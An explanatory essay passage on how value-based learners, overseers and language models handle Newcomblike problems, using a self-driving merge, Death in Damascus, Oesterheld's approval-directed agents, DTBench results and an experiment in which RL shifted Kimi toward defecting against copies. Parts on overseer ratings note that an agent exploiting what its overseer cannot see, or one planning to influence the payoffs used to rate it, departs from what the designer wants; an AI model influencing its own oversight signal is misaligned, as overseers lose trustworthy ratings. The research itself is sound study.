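- If its policy settles down, its estimates approach the true values for that policy.

If the policy of such a learner converges, the policy it converges to must be ratifiable in every state that it visits infinitely often.

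The proof works by contradiction, which the merge illustrates. If the car settles on always holding, apart from an occasional yield to explore, its estimates will approach 10 for holding and 15 for yielding. A learner that picks the action with the highest estimate will then start yielding, so it hadn't settled. The same argument rules out every mixture of the two actions, because yielding is always worth 5 more. That leaves only the policy of always yielding, under which yielding earns 5 and holding earns 0. So if a value-based learner converges at this merge, it converges to the worst policy in the table.

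Q-learning and Sarsa both meet the accuracy condition if they store a separate value for each state and action, never stop exploring and use suitable learning rates. The environment must also be continuous, meaning a small change in the policy causes only a small change in how others respond. The theorem also covers neural networks if their estimates become accurate.

Bell and colleagues also prove that a continuous process always has at least one ratifiable policy. A discontinuous process may have none. Langlois and Everitt's example is discontinuous because the overseer steps in only if the policy is certain to continue.

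A learner that stops exploring faces a weaker requirement. The actions it still takes must be equally good, but an action it has given up could be better. Any policy that always picks the same action meets this requirement. A car that stopped trying to yield early in training could therefore keep holding and earn 10, but it would reach this best policy only because it had failed to find out that yielding earns more. A car that stopped trying to hold would also meet the requirement, and it would earn 5.

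In some problems, even the weaker requirement excludes the best policy. Bell and colleagues give an example with two actions, in which x is the probability of choosing the first:

first action earns 1 − 100(x − ½)²

second action earns −100(x − ½)²

The environment heavily penalizes a predictable policy, so the best policy takes the first action with probability x = 0.505 and earns about 0.5. But the first action always earns 1 more than the second, so a learner that keeps exploring can converge only to x = 1, which earns −24.

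Other problems have several ratifiable policies. Imagine two copies of a policy that have to choose the same meeting point without communicating. They each earn 2 if they meet at the first point, 1 if they meet at the second and 0 if they miss each other. Always choosing the first point is ratifiable, and so is always choosing the second, because a copy that went to the first point alone would earn nothing. A third ratifiable policy chooses the first point with probability 1/3. The theorem allows a learner to settle on any of these, so it could end up always choosing the second point and earning half of what it would earn at the first. When both players in a symmetric game follow the same policy, that policy is ratifiable exactly when the pair is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player could gain by changing alone.

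### When the best policy is ratifiable

Ratifiability doesn't always conflict with a good outcome. In Death in Damascus, a problem from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, Death will come for you tomorrow. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and you die if Death is in the same city. Death has already chosen a city by predicting what you will do.

Bell and colleagues give 10 points for survival and have Death choose each city with the same probability as the policy does. If you stay in Damascus with probability x, then staying earns 10(1 − x) on average and fleeing earns 10x. A policy that always makes the same choice earns 0. The best policy picks each city half the time and earns 5. It is also the only ratifiable policy, because staying and fleeing earn the same amount only when x = 1/2.

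We can divide the derivative here too. Overall, the policy earns 20x(1 − x), and its derivative is

dJ/dx = (10 − 20x) + (10 − 20x)

where one bracket is the direct part and the other is the response term. They are equal for every x, so feedback on single actions points towards the best policy even though it leaves out the response. If you stay in Damascus too often, Aleppo is both the safer city tomorrow and the one that makes you harder to predict. At the merge, yielding is better on any one day but makes drivers leave less room on all the others.

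A learner can still fail to reach the best policy. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimated value, except for a small fraction ε of the time, when it tries something else. It can't mix two actions equally, so Bell and colleagues' theorem implies that it never converges in Death in Damascus if it keeps exploring while ε shrinks to zero. Over the long run it may spend half its days in each city, but this doesn't help because Death predicts its current policy. With ε = 0.01, it earns only about 0.2 a day.

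Softmax learners can mix their actions, because they choose each one with a probability proportional to e^(Q/β), where Q is the action's estimated value and β is a temperature. At a high temperature, they choose almost at random, and as the temperature falls they favour the action with the highest estimate more strongly. Bell and colleagues tested softmax learners on a version of the problem in which meeting Death in Aleppo still earns 5. In this version, the best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. It earns 6.7 on average, while always going to Aleppo earns 5.

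In the simulations, the temperature at step n was n^−α, so a larger α meant faster cooling. The researchers ran 20,000 simulations for each α that was a multiple of 0.025, and 510,000 for each multiple of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55, where the results changed sharply. They counted a run as successful if the learner valued going to Aleppo at 5.5 or more after 5,000 steps. The learner reliably reached the mixed policy when the temperature fell slowly enough, but became less likely to reach it with faster cooling.

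### When learning never settles

Slow cooling isn't always enough. Bell and colleagues constructed a process with three actions, the Repellor Problem, in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each action a third of the time. Action i has an expected reward of

π(next action) + 8,788 · π(i) · (π(1) − ¼)(π(2) − ¼)(π(3) − ¼)

The next action after the third is the first, and the long product applies only if all three probabilities are at least ¼. When the three actions are equally likely, each is worth about 2.03, so the policy is ratifiable.

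But a small departure from it makes a larger one look better. Suppose the probabilities are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. The three actions are then worth about 2.05, 1.94 and 1.92, so the learner will choose the first even more often. Once any probability falls below ¼, the long product disappears and only the chance of the next action counts. When the policy mostly chooses the first action, the third looks best. When it mostly chooses the third, the second looks best, and when it mostly chooses the second, the first looks best again. Throughout this cycle the policy earns less than a third of a point per step, down from 2.03 at the start.

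Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax learner almost surely never converges in this problem if it keeps exploring, its temperature falls to zero and it updates all its estimates at the same rate. The rewards must also vary randomly in a way that prevents exact ties between the estimates. A ratifiable policy always exists, and in this problem it is a good one, but these learners can't converge to it.

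The Repellor Problem is artificial. Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors is a more natural example, but the evidence for it is weaker. The opponent chooses each move with the same probability as the learner, and a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Always playing rock leads to a draw every time and earns 0, the best possible average. But this policy isn't ratifiable, because playing paper against an opponent who always plays rock would earn 1. The only ratifiable policy is to play each move a third of the time, which earns an average of (1 + 0 − 10)/3 = −3, the worst possible.

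Bell and colleagues conjecture that slowly cooling softmax learners don't converge in this game, and they plot five runs in which the chance of playing rock keeps changing. They also believe that an ε-greedy learner doesn't even settle into playing each move a stable share of the time. In five runs with ε = 0.01, it cycled between the moves, and the cycles kept getting longer. Five runs of each learner can't rule out eventual convergence.

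They do prove some limits on what an ε-greedy learner can do without settling, at least in problems with one state. Suppose ε shrinks to zero and the share of time spent on each action converges. All the actions that keep a positive share must then earn the same amount when the policy always chooses them. This explains how the learner can divide its time between Damascus and Aleppo, which both earn 0 when always chosen. If more than one action keeps a positive share, each must also have an alternative that looks at least as good while the learner is choosing it, or the learner would never switch.

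In ordinary rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the policy, some value-based learners find the best policy, an equal mixture of the three moves. Game theorists have studied a similar process called fictitious play since the 1950s, in which players repeatedly respond to each other's past behaviour. It too converges in some games and cycles in others.

### How much do real drivers respond?

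Most of a self-driving car's surroundings don't depend on its policy. A wet road is equally slippery whatever the car's policy, and a driver who has never heard of the fleet will treat its cars like any others. Bell and colleagues expect most real settings to be only partly Newcomblike, which is one reason they think value-based learning is still worth developing.

We can test this objection on the merge. Suppose a share w of drivers respond to how often these cars hold, while the others leave room half the time whatever the fleet does. The response term falls from 10 to 10w, so

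dJ/dp = −5 + 10w

If 20% of drivers respond, yielding is still the right policy. A fleet that switches from always holding to always yielding gains 3 per merge, rather than the 5 you would expect from feedback on single actions. Once more than half of drivers respond, the same feedback trains a worse policy.

The break-even point depends on how much the response is worth compared with the direct gain. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of Newcomb's problem in which the opaque box can hold 10 and the transparent box always holds 1. The predictor reads the policy with an accuracy between 50% (a coin toss) and 100%. Taking only the opaque box becomes the better policy once the accuracy passes 55%. A setting that responds only slightly to the policy can therefore still mislead a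 learner, if that response has a large effect on the reward.

For the merge, we need to know how strongly drivers respond to cautious cars. The clearest evidence that people exploit a cautious policy comes from a simple online game. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019), people drove a virtual car across a one-lane bridge while a self-driving car approached from the other side. Each participant played 20 rounds and earned up to 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took to cross. The car nearer the bridge had the right of way, but the self-driving car would back off to avoid a collision.

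About 85% of participants bullied the car at least once, forcing it to give way when it had the right of way. In the control group of 18 people, the car always backed off, and all 16 people who bullied it once did so again. One explained that the car was "completely submissive", so they looked after themselves. For another 37 people, the car sounded its horn when someone bullied it and then blocked the bridge in the next round. Of the 31 who bullied this car once, only 17 did so again. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0016), although the horn may explain some of it.

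These participants were responding to the car's policy, since they had to learn over several rounds that it would back off. But they were paid to be quick and faced no danger, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how often people would do this on a real road.

Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, tested 18 drivers on a real road in the Netherlands. The same professional drove the test car in every run, but in some runs the car had a fake sensor on the roof and a sticker that read "Self-driving". Participants lowered a hand to mark the last moment at which they would still pull out in front of the approaching car. They accepted smaller gaps when the car was labelled self-driving, and left less distance after overtaking it. Positive information about the car led to even closer interactions.

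The experimenters kept the test car's driving similar in both conditions, so this result separates the effect of drivers' expectations from the effect of the car's behavior. This separation is needed to show a response to the policy. But the sample was small, and lowering a hand carries none of the risk of pulling out.

Other experiments have found no such effect. *In the driver's mind* (2024) reports that participants overtook in the same way whether the oncoming vehicle was automated or human-driven. It cites three earlier studies of gaps in traffic that also found no significant difference. Participants in these four studies were not told how the automated vehicle would behave, whereas those in Soni and colleagues' study and another that found an effect were. The paper suggests that beliefs about automated vehicles may explain the conflict, but leaves this to future work. If it is right,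 the response term could be close to zero when a fleet is new and grow as drivers get to know it, in which case a short trial would miss most of the response.

The best data from ordinary traffic come from Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026). In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, they searched 25,906 recordings made by cars from Waymo, a driverless taxi company. They found 706 cases of a human driver cutting in front of the Waymo car and 3,172 of a human driver cutting in front of another human driver nearby.

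| | In front of the Waymo car | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap at similar speeds | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |

Drivers cutting in typically left about two metres less in front of the Waymo car than in front of other cars, and the difference remained when Alhuraish and colleagues compared cars travelling at similar speeds. This would fit with people taking advantage of a cautious car, but the shortest gaps were less common in front of the Waymo car. The cars that cut in were also usually faster than the Waymo car, by a median of 6.9 km/h, so many of the gaps were probably widening.

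The recordings can't show why drivers cut in. Alhuraish and colleagues point out that Waymo's cars keep a longer distance from the vehicle ahead, which may create openings that human drivers wouldn't leave. A driver could use one of these openings without knowing anything about self-driving cars. The driver would then be responding to the car's actions, and an ordinary decision process can represent that.

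Some people openly say they exploit these cars. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her* reports that a woman said she goes first at stop signs whenever she meets a Waymo, even when it isn't her turn. Business Insider reported that the head of Uber's self-driving unit said people felt they could be more aggressive because its cars would allow it. These accounts show that the behaviour exists, but not how common it is.

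The evidence makes some response from drivers likely, but doesn't establish whether it is large enough to reverse the effect of training at a real merge. The Waymo recordings compare self-driving cars with human drivers, while the response term depends on how drivers react when the same fleet changes its policy. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that Waymo has since reprogrammed its cars to drive more aggressively. If drivers had been cutting in because they expected the cars to give way, they should cut in less as they get used to the new behaviour, and the gaps they leave should move closer to those they leave for human drivers.

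## Whose decision theory does the trained policy follow?

An overseer who rates actions in a Newcomblike problem has to decide whether to credit an action only for what it causes or also for what it reveals. The agent faces the same choice when it works out which action will earn the best rating. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, asks whose choice determines what the agent does when the two differ.

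### Conditioning and intervening

In this version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice you make. Evidential decision theory values an action by what you should expect on learning that you took it. If you learn that you took only the opaque box, the predictor probably expected that and put the million in:

one box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000

both boxes: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

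Causal decision theory values an action by what it brings about. The predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and you can't change that now. If m is the probability that it is full, then

one box: m × $1,000,000

both boxes: m × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever m is, and so whatever the predictor expected.

The theories use different probabilities for the hidden state s, which here is whether the box is full. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, define them in roughly this way, where U is the utility of the outcome:

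evidential: E[U | a] = Σₛ P(s | a) · U(s, a)

causal: E[U | do(a)] = Σₛ P(s) · U(s, a)

The first formula conditions on the action, so taking both boxes counts as evidence that the opaque one is empty. The second intervenes on the action. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, do(a) means setting the action from outside, which changes its effects but gives no evidence about its causes.

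*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) points out that the two values also require different data. To estimate the evidential value, you can watch similar agents face the problem and record what they chose and what they got. Estimating the causal value requires a randomised trial, in which someone assigns the actions in a way the predictor can't foresee. The car company's experiment was such a trial, because other drivers didn't know which action each car had picked that morning.

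Evidential theory tends to leave people richer in Newcomb's problem, but it leads to odd choices in other cases. Everitt and colleagues describe a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Stroking a kitten is pleasant and can't infect you, but infected people are more likely to do it. Under the simple form of evidential theory, you shouldn't stroke the kitten, because doing so would be evidence that you're infected. Under causal theory, that is no reason to avoid it. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% favoured taking both boxes, 21.3% favoured taking one, and the rest chose neither answer.

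### The overseer's formula and the agent's

Oesterheld models an approval-directed agent that makes a single choice. The overseer then rates it by the expected value of U, which represents what the designer wants from the world. The overseer knows the action a, may have made some observation o of the world, and may have extra information e about how to work out the rating. There are two ways to calculate the rating R:

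evidential overseer: R = E[U | a, o, e]

causal overseer: R = E[U | do(a), o, e]

The agent picks the action with the highest expected rating, and there are two ways to calculate that as well:

evidential agent: maximise E[R | a]

causal agent: maximise E[R | do(a)]

Once the agent has taken one box, even an overseer who follows causal decision theory expects it to have won $900,000 on average. The theories differ only on whether to use that figure when choosing. But the agent chooses by the ratings, so if she reports $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both, she will train it to take one box. She wants it to take both, so she would instead report the values given by the causal formula, which are $500,000 and $501,000 if she thinks m is 0.5, even though she knows that both are poor estimates of what the agent won.

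### What the overseer sees before rating

In Oesterheld's first case, the overseer sees how much money the agent made. If U is the money, the rating is the same under either formula, because the action adds nothing to what the overseer has seen. The agent then maximises money according to its own decision theory, taking one box if it is evidential and both if it is causal.

In the second case, the money goes to something the overseer values, but the overseer doesn't see the amount and must base its rating on the agent's choice alone. An evidential overseer rates taking one box at 900,000 and taking both at 101,000. A causal agent will therefore take one box, because its choice causes the rating, even though it still believes that its choice can't affect what is in the box. An evidential agent with a causal overseer takes both boxes, because the overseer rates taking both at 501,000 and taking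 one at 500,000.

| Agent's theory | Overseer's theory | Behaviour if the overseer sees the payoff first | Behaviour if the overseer rates from the action alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Causal | Causal | Causal |
| Causal | Evidential | Causal | Evidential |
| Evidential | Causal | Evidential | Causal |
| Evidential | Evidential | Evidential | Evidential |

Christiano, who made the case for approval-directed agents, had mentioned the result in the last column in 2014 but hadn't proved it.

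### Why the result holds

The proof relies on the law of total expectation, which says that the average of the estimates you might have after learning more, weighted by their probabilities, equals the estimate you have now. An agent that takes one box has a 90% chance of getting $1,000,000 and a 10% chance of getting nothing. The average is $900,000, which is what the agent expected before anyone looked.

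Start with the first case, with an evidential agent and an evidential overseer. The agent's expected rating is an average over what the overseer might learn:

E[R | a] = E[ E[U | a, o, e] | a ] = E[U | a]

If the overseer is causal, the inner term becomes E[U | do(a), o, e]. But in this case the observation already contains all the information about U that the overseer could get from the action, so both versions of the inner term equal E[U | o, e]. A causal agent takes the outer average using the probabilities that hold after do(a). These are still ordinary probabilities, so the law of total expectation applies and gives E[U | do(a)].

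In the second case there is no observation, and the rating depends only on a and e. For an evidential agent with a causal overseer,

E[R | a] = Σₑ P(e) · E[U | do(a), e] = E[U | do(a)]

We can write P(e) here because the agent's action carries no information about e. A causal agent gets the same answer because its action is connected to the rating only by causing it, so E[R | do(a)] = E[R | a].

Both arguments work only if the agent and the overseer average utilities. Oesterheld notes that this makes the result hard to extend to theories that don't calculate an expected utility.

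### Rating before observing

A designer who wants the trained policy to follow the overseer's decision theory should collect each rating before the overseer learns how the action turned out. If the overseer rates the action after learning the outcome, the policy will follow the agent's decision theory instead, which the designer may not know.

Real overseers will often see something of both the action and its results. Oesterheld doesn't analyse these mixed cases, but we can work one out for Newcomb's problem. Suppose the overseer sees the payoff with probability q, and otherwise rates from the choice alone. With a causal overseer and an evidential agent, taking one box gains 799,000 in expected rating when the overseer sees the payoff and loses 1,000 when she doesn't. The agent therefore takes one box if q exceeds 1 in 800. With an evidential overseer and a causal agent, the agent takes one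 box until q exceeds 799 in 800. In both cases the agent follows the evidential recommendation for almost all values of q, because the evidential gain from taking one box is 799 times the causal loss. A causal overseer who wants an evidential agent to take both boxes would have to avoid seeing nearly all of the payoffs.

Rating before observing makes the ratings less accurate, and Oesterheld warns that this may slow down the agent's learning. The overseer's mistakes about the world also last longer. If the predictor guesses by tossing a coin, both theories favour taking both boxes, but an overseer who believes the predictor is 90% accurate will keep rating one-boxing at 900,000. An overseer who looked at the payoffs would soon notice the mistake, since half of the agents that took one box would get nothing. The overseer could use past payoffs to improve later ratings, but an agent that plans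 ahead might then have a reason to influence those payoffs.

If the designer wants the overseer to consider both the action and its results, Oesterheld advises making sure that the agent and the overseer use the same decision theory.

### Testing the assumptions

Oesterheld assumes that the overseer knows everything the agent knows, a condition that informed oversight struggles to meet. Suppose the agent can see the million in the opaque box. MacDermott and colleagues explain that evidential theory then agrees with causal theory, because the agent's choice is no longer evidence about the contents. Taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000. But an evidential overseer who doesn't know that the agent looked will still rate one box at 900,000 and both at 101,000. The agent therefore takes one box and gives up $1,000, although both theories would recommend taking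 both boxes given what the agent knows.

The model also covers only one decision. Everitt and colleagues find two natural ways to extend evidential decision theory to a sequence of decisions, depending on whether the agent treats its next action or its whole policy as evidence, but only one natural way to extend causal decision theory. An instruction to "rate evidentially" is therefore ambiguous for a policy that acts many times.

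The motorway merge shows how much this can matter. Holding earns 10p and yielding earns 5 + 10p, where p is both the probability of holding and the chance that other drivers leave room. A supervisor who knows that p is 0.8 learns nothing about other drivers from seeing which action the car sampled. Conditioning and intervening then give the same ratings, 8 for holding and 13 for yielding, so even an evidential supervisor trains the car to yield.

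Now suppose a supervisor doesn't know the policy and thinks the fleet is equally likely to always hold or always yield. If they see the car hold, they infer that drivers leave it room, so the evidential rating is 10. If they see it yield, they infer that drivers don't, so the rating is 5. The causal ratings are 5 for holding and 10 for yielding. Evidential ratings favour the better policy here only because the supervisor doesn't know which policy the car follows, and the advantage disappears as they learn it.

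Philosophers have a related argument called the "tickle" defence. An agent that has examined its own beliefs and desires may learn nothing more about itself from its action, and evidential theory would then agree with causal theory. Huttegger argues in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that some processes of rational deliberation do break the correlation in this way, though he calls his proposal modest.

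Oesterheld allows the single decision to be the choice of a whole policy, which avoids the problem at the merge. Other drivers form their expectations after the company releases the policy, so the policy causes those expectations, and both theories prefer a fleet that always holds. But the overseer then has to rate whole policies and predict how drivers will respond to each, which is much harder than correcting one merge.

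### What learning algorithms do

The theorem also assumes that the agent already has a model of the world and a decision theory. Most trained policies start with neither, so we have to look at which behavior their training rewards.

One simple rule is to repeat whatever was followed by high rewards in similar problems. *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that this rule matches evidential theory. With the 90% predictor, past choices of one box would average about $900,000, and past choices of both about $101,000. The simulated robot behaved this way when it learned to repair an oil leak if the predictions were accurate enough.

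The match fails if the predictor tracks only the policy's probabilities, as drivers do at the merge. A value-based learner that keeps exploring can then settle only on taking both boxes. So the same algorithm can appear to follow evidential decision theory in one environment and causal decision theory in another.

Learning is easier when the overseer rates from the action alone and always uses the same formula. Each action then has a fixed average rating, whatever the predictor does, and an ordinary learning algorithm only has to find the action with the highest average. The last column of the table should therefore apply to many trained policies that have no decision theory of their own.

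### How language models answer

Language models can discuss these problems, so researchers can ask them directly. In 2024, Oesterheld and co-authors introduced a set of questions to do this, now called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the current version has 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers and test whether a model can work out, for example, what a given theory recommends. Guessing would score 40% on them. The other 130 ask about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it would advise taking one box, and have no correct answer.

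The strongest models now make few mistakes on questions that test their understanding of decision theory. Claude Fable 5 got 98% right in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). This accuracy matters when interpreting answers about which theory a model favors, because a model that misunderstands causal theory might reject it by accident. *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, a University of Latvia thesis based on 5,760 model answers, found 84% support for evidential theory. But the models got 93.8% of questions about evidential theory right and only 48.7% of those about causal theory, so some of that support may come from confusion.

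But confusion doesn't explain the overall pattern well. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* recounts the 2024 research's finding that more capable models were more likely to take one box. It also describes an informal test from early 2026 in which seven leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and ChatGPT 5.2, all chose one box. The post's author asked each model for its "personal" answer and didn't repeat the questions systematically, so the stated confidence levels mean little.

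Two follow-up questions help show whether the models were reasoning evidentially. The first cut the million-dollar prize to $1,001. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,001 ≈ $991 on average and taking both is worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001 ≈ $1,010. Evidential theory, like causal theory, therefore recommends taking both, though the post treats switching as a sign of unprincipled reasoning. Only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both. Grok did the calculation and still took one box.

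The second was the smoking lesion problem, in which a gene causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. It has the same structure as the parasite example. Simple evidential theory advises against smoking. One model declined to answer and the other six chose to smoke, though Kimi had low confidence.

Taking one box and smoking fits functional decision theory better than either of the main theories. MacDermott and colleagues summarise functional decision theory as choosing how you would like every instance of your decision procedure to behave. The predictor in Newcomb's problem may be modelling that procedure, but the gene in the smoking problem isn't an instance of it. When other researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which theory they preferred, both named functional decision theory in 100 out of 100 answers. The models may have picked up this view from online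 writing about decision theory, where it is popular.

Answers to attitude questions can also reflect things other than a preference between decision theories. One question asks whether an assistant must warn a programmer that her AI agent will learn to behave more causally than evidentially. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as the causal answer. According to a comment quoted with *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the question is obviously about more than which theory the model prefers. A model might answer "no" because it thinks the warning is unnecessary.

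### Training can change the answers

Training against copies can change a model's views as well as its choices. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself that read the same prompt. Each player earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the other loses 1. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating, because two copies that always make the same choice do best that way. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because one copy's choice doesn't affect the other's.

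The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt and graded each one by its average score against the other 15. Training then reinforced answers that beat the group's average. Take a group with 12 cooperators and 4 defectors:

cooperator: (11 × 1 − 4 × 1) / 15 = 0.47

defector: (12 × 2 + 3 × 0) / 15 = 1.60

The group's average is 0.75, so the advantage is −0.28 for cooperating and +0.85 for defecting. Training makes defection more likely, even though a group earns 0 if all its members defect and 1 if they all cooperate. As in the merge case, every grade is accurate, but comparing answers within a group leaves out the effect of changing the whole policy. The grades come from payoffs rather than from the action alone, so an overseer's evidential views would not have affected them.

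After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to say that causal decision theory is correct. On the 130 attitude questions, 24 answers changed from evidential to causal and 2 changed the other way, a net loss of about a third of its evidential answers. It answered "yes" in 18 of 20 samples when asked whether cooperating with a copy is irrational, up from none before training.

The shift in abstract discussion is the more surprising result, but it may not mean that Kimi learned to reason causally. A commenter on the post suggests that the model may associate causal decision theory with defecting in prisoner's dilemmas, so training it to defect would also make it favor that theory. The researchers designed the experiment to produce the effect with few resources. They think developers are very unlikely to train released models on games like this one, and they expect more general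 multi-agent training to push models towards causal reasoning more weakly and noisily. They don't yet know how large the effect would be there, or whether later training could easily reverse it.

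## Which training methods take other agents' responses into account?

Accurate corrections trained the fleet to yield at every merge because each correction compared two actions at a single merge, where drivers' expectations were already fixed. To credit the policy with changing those expectations, a training method needs information that no single merge provides. It can get this information by observing how drivers adapt over time, estimating how they respond, or predicting how they learn. Alternatively, it can plan for the worst response that the designer thinks possible, which doesn't require this information.

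### Scoring whole policies

The most direct approach is to keep a policy fixed until the other agents have adapted to it, then score the policy as a whole. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) analyzes what this approach can achieve and its drawbacks. In the paper's setting, a learner picks one action in each of T rounds and sees only the resulting loss, a number between 0 and 1 that may depend on everything the learner has done so far.

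The usual way to judge such a learner is by its regret, which compares its total loss with that of a fixed action. If Xₜ is the learner's action in round t, fₜ is the loss and y is the fixed action, then

regret = max over y of E[ Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y) ]

The second sum describes something that can't happen. Everyone reacts to what the learner really did, while the learner somehow plays y without anyone noticing. Policy regret compares the learner with someone who played y all along, so that others react to y:

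policy regret = E[ Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) ] − min over y of Σₜ fₜ(y, …, y)

The merge is scored in rewards instead of losses, so regret is the reward the fleet missed. Once drivers have adapted, the two measures rank the fleet's policies in opposite orders over 1,000 merges.

| Fleet's policy | Total reward | Regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yield | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Always hold | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

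When drivers expect the car to yield, holding at one merge earns nothing, so the yielding fleet has no ordinary regret. But it would have earned twice as much by holding all along. The holding fleet has a regret of 5 per merge because a surprise yield would have earned 15 instead of 10. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) asks whether a learner with no policy regret must also have no ordinary regret, and the merge example shows that it can have some. Arora and colleagues also point out that an algorithm can lower its ordinary regret by making the alternatives look bad. The yielding fleet does this by accident when it teaches drivers to push in, which makes holding worthless.

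No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret if other agents' responses can depend on actions from any earlier round. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent that responds only to the learner's first action. Suppose that action is y with probability 0.5. If it is y, the opponent imposes a loss of 1 in every later round, and otherwise it imposes none. The learner's average loss is then about 0.5 per round, whatever it does later, whereas always playing a different action would have led to no loss. For the fleet, this would mean that drivers always respond to it according to how it drove on its first day.

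The learner can do better if others remember only the last m rounds. It divides the time into blocks of τ rounds, with τ larger than m, repeats one action throughout each block, and learns from the block's average loss. If an ordinary algorithm has a regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, the block version has a policy regret of at most

τ · R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

The first term is the regret from treating each block as a single large round. The second accounts for the m rounds at the start of each block when others are still reacting to the previous block, and the third covers any rounds left over at the end. With a standard algorithm for choosing among a few actions, R(J) grows with √J. Longer blocks then increase the first term and reduce the second, and a block length proportional to T^(1/3) best balances the two. Policy regret then grows with T^(2/3), so the average regret per round falls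 towards zero.

To apply this to the merge, suppose drivers expect the fleet to behave as it did on average over the last 30 days, and the fleet alternates between periods of holding and periods of yielding.

| Block length | Average reward for holding | Average reward for yielding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day, in random order | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 30 days | 4.8 | 10.2 |
| 60 days | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| 90 days | 8.3 | 6.7 |
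| 90 days, ignoring the first 30 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

The top row shows the company's misleading experiment. Even with blocks twice as long as drivers' memory, the results slightly favour yielding, because each yielding block begins with drivers who still expect the car to hold. Ignoring the first 30 days of each block gives the right values. Arora and colleagues recommend this when the designer knows m. For one class of problems, their bound then grows with the cube root of m instead of with m + 1.

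An overseer can score a block without knowing why drivers behave as they do. The overseer can also compare clips, as long as they come from the ends of different blocks rather than from the same week. But two 90-day blocks take six months and provide only one comparison between two policies, however many merges the cars make, and the weather or the roads may change in that time. The company could save time by testing the policies in different cities at the same time, provided that drivers in one city don't hear about the cars in the other.

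The general guarantee requires far more data, because it covers opponents who choose the losses to do as much harm as possible. With two actions and a memory of six rounds, the bound on average policy regret is about 0.15 per round after a million rounds and 0.015 after a billion. If each round is a day, a million rounds take more than 2,700 years. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) proved in *Bandits with Switching Costs* that no algorithm can improve on the T^(2/3) rate by more than logarithmic factors. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) shows that seeing the loss of every action in each round doesn't help either. An overseer who knows how well yielding would have worked today still doesn't know how well it would work among drivers who are used to it.

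### Modelling the response

A designer who can predict how others respond doesn't have to test every policy. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that change what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let D(θ) be the distribution of outcomes when the bank uses a model with parameters θ, and let ℓ be the model's loss on an outcome z. The model's performative risk is

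PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ)

A performatively optimal model has the lowest possible risk. A performatively stable model is the best one for the outcomes it causes, so retraining it on data from those outcomes wouldn't change it. Stability is much the same as ratifiability. At the merge, always yielding is stable, but always holding is optimal.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, to which we have added example numbers. Each toss comes with a label X, which is +1 or −1. The model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + 0.2X + 0.25θX, so a forecast further from ½ makes the coin more biased. The loss is the squared error. Starting from θ = 0, retraining gives 0.2, then 0.25, then 0.2625, and settles at 0.267. When X is +1, this stable model gives heads a 76.7% chance, which matches the true probability.

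The optimal model has θ = 0.4. It forecasts a 90% chance of heads, although heads comes up only 80% of the time. This exaggeration reduces the average squared error from 0.179 to 0.170 because it makes the coin more predictable.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

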